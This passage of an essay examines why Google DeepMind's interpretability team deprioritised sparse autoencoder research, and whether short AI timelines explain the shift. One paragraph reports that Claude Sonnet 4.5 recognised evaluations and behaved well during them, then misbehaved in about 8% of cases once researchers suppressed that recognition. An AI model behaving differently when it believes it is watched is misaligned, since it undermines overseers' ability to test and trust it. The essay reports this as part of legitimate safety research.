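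The team learned more when it tried to use sparse autoencoders for a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues on the team tested whether the technique could help detect harmful intent in kinds of user prompts that the detector hadn't seen in training. It did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity directly. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

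In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported similar results. The technique looked promising at first on several tasks, but simple alternatives did about as well. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also took part in this work, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, the researchers don't seem to have been looking for a reason to abandon the technique. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says they "really wanted SAEs to win" and describes how gains kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong, simple method for comparison.

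Meanwhile, a simple method had solved an important problem. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers there took the difference in the model's internal activity between contrasting prompts and used it to suppress this recognition. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best version of the method needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

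In its section on why it changed direction, the team cites disappointing progress and newer models that behave in ways worth studying. It discusses timelines elsewhere, saying that it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It particularly values work that is useful within two to five years, because it thinks AI with general human-level abilities could arrive that soon. The team also mentions in its central claim that timelines are plausibly short. Nanda doesn't give timelines as a reason in his talk.

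| Reason for the change | Would it hold if such AI were 20 years away? |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders lost to simple methods in practical tests | Yes |
| A complete account of a model still looks out of reach | Less strongly, since there would be more time to find one |
| Newer models make more safety problems possible to study | Yes |
| Older techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools | Yes, if models keep changing quickly |
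| Work that pays off within two to five years is especially valuable | No |

The team says that frequent tests would be worthwhile even if such AI were 20 years away, because research with feedback progresses faster. So most of its stated case doesn't depend on short timelines. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, likewise attributes the probable end of the most ambitious vision to technical and practical barriers.

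The case is therefore weak support for the claim that urgency drives researchers out of good directions. The team spent about a year on the technique and seems to have changed direction more because of its test results than because of urgency. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and it wants some of the field to continue with the ambitious aim.

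But people's stated reasons can leave out some of what influenced them. The team admits that the ambitious aim might succeed with more time and investment. A team that expected to have 20 years might have seen the same poor results as a setback and tried to improve the technique. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on particular tasks in 2024 and 2025, but a judgement that they won't catch up soon enough depends partly on how much time there is.

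The most serious objection to the change comes from a critic in the comments on Google DeepMind's account, who argues that people can rarely say in advance how a great breakthrough will be useful. He imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them, and being limited to plans that would work within ten years. He also expects such a limit to create a sense of scarcity. The reply was that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

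They disagree mainly about whether such improvements can be relied on to help. The critic accepts that the improvements might reduce the risk, but thinks this would take luck and that they could easily do harm. He wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Someone who agrees with him may see the change as a loss even if AI is 30 years away, while someone who expects modest improvements to do more good than harm may welcome it on any timeline. A critic can therefore think the team left too early without believing that it panicked.

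The team's working rules are more likely than its choice of goal to make researchers abandon a direction too early. In exploratory projects, the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an approach is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. It allows more time when experiments are slow, and lets people continue if they are making progress or still have ideas. It also suggests trying another approach to the same problem, so dropping an approach after two weeks doesn't have to mean abandoning the direction.

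Short trials are often worthwhile even without a deadline. A researcher can run three two-week trials in six weeks. One six-week trial will yield more good approaches on average only if it is more than three times as likely to succeed as a two-week trial. That will sometimes be true, because some ideas produce no results for the first month.

Google DeepMind's team describes one such project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which began with the vague question of what a model's assistant character is. The researchers tried things without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a measurable task from the start. It thinks Lindsey's group can explore more freely because it has unusually good judgement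 and early access to new models. Successes like this are also easier to hear about than projects where researchers explored for two months and found nothing.

Comparisons with simple methods can also lead researchers to abandon a direction early. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler alternatives, the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding. Suppose a simple method scores 80 and will never improve, while a new one scores 60 this year and gains 15 points a year. The new method will be ahead in two years, but researchers who compared the two this year would abandon it. Most methods that start behind probably stay behind, so the comparison is still useful, but it should include how fast each method is improving as well as its current score.

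In this example, if the researcher expects to have ten years, she can wait two for the new method to overtake the old one, but if she expects to have only two, she may reasonably use the method that works today. A team could find out how much its forecast affects such decisions by writing down, before the next round of tests, how poor the results would have to be for it to abandon the direction if AI were three years away, and how poor if it were twenty. If the two thresholds are the same and the team abandons the direction after better results than that, its forecast can't explain the decision.
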